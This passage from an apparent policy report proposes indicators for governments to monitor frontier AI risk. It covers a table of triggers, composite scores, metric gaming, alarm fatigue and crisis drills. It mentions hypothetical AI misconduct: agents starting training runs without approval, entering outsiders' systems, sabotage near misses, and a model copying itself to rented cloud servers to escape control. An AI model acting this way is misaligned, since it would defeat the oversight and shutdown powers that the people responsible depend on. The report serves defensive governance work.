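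More elaborate statistics can't remove the trade-off. *CENTRY* (2026), a statistical model for continuously monitoring AI risk, provides mathematical limits on false alarms and detection delay. But if its limit on the average delay were two weeks, it would guarantee with 90% confidence only that detection takes no more than 20 weeks. The false-alarm limit also assumes a stable baseline, which is rare in frontier AI. *Applying AI to Strategic Warning* (Balakrishnan, Knack and Clancy, 2025) describes a similar problem in forecasting wars and coups, which are too rare and too poorly recorded to support reliable predictive models.

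### The assembled picture

The table lists the indicators with their suppliers, checks and readers. The access column uses the same four tiers as the example training run (public, regulator, cleared and allied). The trigger values are illustrations, and no government has adopted them. "Reported now" means outsiders receive the figure regularly, and "partly" means the figure covers only some developers, arrives irregularly or is based on estimates.

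| Indicator | Supplier | Pace | Check | Access | Trigger and first response | Status |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chip stocks | Chip makers, cloud operators | Quarterly | Sales and power records, inspections | Totals public, sites regulator | Suppliers' records exceed declared stock by 5%: inspect | Partly |
| Size of training runs | Developers | At the start, then monthly | Cloud records, power patterns | Regulator, threshold public | Plan for twice the largest known run: book tests during training | Partly |
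| Share of compute for capabilities research | Developers | Every two weeks | Sampled job logs | Regulator | Share exceeds a pledged limit: audit | Missing |
| Time horizon | Outside testers | Each major checkpoint | Private tasks | Public after release | Three standard deviations above trend: second team tests | Partly |
| Cyber ability | Developers, NSA, AISI | Each major checkpoint | Second team, same tools | Cleared, allied | Model beats a defended test network: warn software makers | Partly |
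| Biological uplift | Developers, national laboratories | Each major checkpoint | Repeated trial | Cleared | Novices do better than with any released model: review release | Partly |
| Safeguard bypasses | Developers, researchers | Within 24 hours | Same task on weaker models | Regulator, other developers | Weaker models fail: consider limiting access | Partly |
| Internal agents' hours and permissions | Developers | Weekly | Agent logs, interviews | Regulator | Agents may start training runs unapproved: review controls | Missing |
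| Research speed-up from AI | Developers | Monthly | Outside review of internal data | Regulator, ranges public | Three times the earlier pace: urgent review | Partly |
| Control incidents | Developers, victims | Within hours | Victims' logs | Regulator, affected states | Agent enters an outsider's system: stop it, tell the victim | Partly |
| Near misses | Developers | 72 hours if a barrier fails, otherwise quarterly | Staged sabotage | Regulator | Rate per agent-hour doubles: inspect monitoring | Missing |
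| Attacks using AI | Victims, cyber agencies | Daily | Matching traces | Cleared, warnings public | One tool hits three sectors in a week: warn publicly | Partly |
| Lag of open-weight models | Outside trackers | Monthly | Repeated tests | Public | Open model matches one that officials restricted: alert defenders | Reported now |
| Weekly users | Developers | Monthly | Audited accounts | Public | Model under review has 100 million users: plan a phased withdrawal | Reported now |
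| Critical services that depend on a model | Customers, agencies | Quarterly | Agent identifiers, spot checks | Regulator | Hospitals or power grids depend on a model under review: arrange a substitute | Missing |

Outside trackers could not fill any of the four missing rows, because developers or their customers hold the records. The cyber row may be more complete than it looks, since the NSA's results under the June order are secret.

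### Why not one overall score?

A minister would find a single number easier to use than 15 rows, but it could give the same score to models that need different responses. Mehta's proposed measure of "effective compute-at-risk", for example, multiplies a model's training compute by its autonomy and its reach, each on a scale from 0 to 1. A model with 100 units of compute, autonomy of 0.9 and reach of 0.1 scores 9, as does a model with 10 units, the same autonomy and a reach of 1. The first may be an internal agent whose controls need inspection, while the second may be a popular product that would be hard to withdraw. Mehta sets a minimum value for reach because a powerful model in a sealed test environment would otherwise score almost zero.

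Mengesha and colleagues rate governments' options in a crisis using separate yes-or-no conditions instead of a total. That keeps the reasons visible, but separate conditions can miss harm spread across several categories. Gomez and colleagues found that two serious cases, one involving sexual deepfakes and the other psychological harm, reached Level 3 in several categories but never the Level 4 that required escalation. The shared picture could keep its rows separate and add a rule that three unusual readings for one developer start a review.

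### Gaming and alarm fatigue

Once a figure can trigger a penalty, companies have a reason to manage it. Sarma and colleagues connect this to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. A developer could keep a training run just below a limit, or move a risky agent to a category with looser rules. Mehta worries that companies might also race to reach a milestone before stricter rules begin, or hide that they have reached it.

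Banks have similar incentives when they use their own models to calculate how risky their loans are. International rules now stop a bank's total risk figure from falling below 72.5% of the result from a standard formula. Mehta proposes that AI developers publish both their own estimate and a standard one, so that auditors could question a large difference. Changing some thresholds regularly would also make them harder to plan around, but it would obscure long-term trends.

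Even truthfully reported data can exhaust reviewers if it sets off too many alarms. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) cites a large computer-security operation in which only about one in 10,000 daily alerts was linked to a real attack. *An AI-Based Public Health Data Monitoring System* (2025) reports that reviewers who faced tens of thousands of alarms grew tired and missed important events, especially in smaller regions. They also couldn't tell whether a run of uninteresting alerts meant a calm day or badly set thresholds.

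Supervisors could slip fake incidents into the feed to test whether analysts notice them. If analysts miss one, a quiet week is less reassuring. Officials should also record how every alarm turned out. According to the CIA's *Strategic Warning*, neither the agency's analysts nor their critics kept a scorecard of successful strategic warnings, so they learned mostly from failures. Failures alone can't show how many correct warnings a stricter threshold would have suppressed.

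### A picture that nobody can act on

Ikani (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, judges warnings by whether analysts understood the threat in time, whether the message reached the right people, and whether those people were willing to respond. A warning can do well on one of these and badly on another. Better data mainly improves the analysis, and it does little if the official who reads it distrusts the source or has no power to intervene.

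Mengesha and colleagues illustrate the problem with an unreleased model that copies itself to rented cloud servers. A government would need to know which agency would detect the copy, which would take charge and what legal power it would have to make the cloud company shut down the servers. In a pilot, the researchers rated 13 of 65 possible government capabilities against crisis scenarios. They judged that governments could seldom use these capabilities in time without preparation, and that the gaps were wider for loss of control than for cyber or biological threats. Each capability had at most two raters, so these results are tentative.

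Mehta concedes that the agencies meant to run the system can't yet compel incident reports, and that official-looking ratios and tiers could give false assurance. But if officials waited for legal powers before collecting any data, they would have no record to use in setting sensible thresholds. A voluntary version could start with the reversible responses, as long as nobody mistook it for a system that could stop a dangerous model.

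Officials could find many of the gaps through drills. Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *AI Emergency Preparedness*, recommend regular drills, written plans with triggers and a clear division of responsibility between agencies. A drill could begin on a Saturday night with a report that an AI agent has entered a hospital's network. Organisers would time how long officials took to identify the developer, confirm the report and reach someone with the power to order a shutdown.
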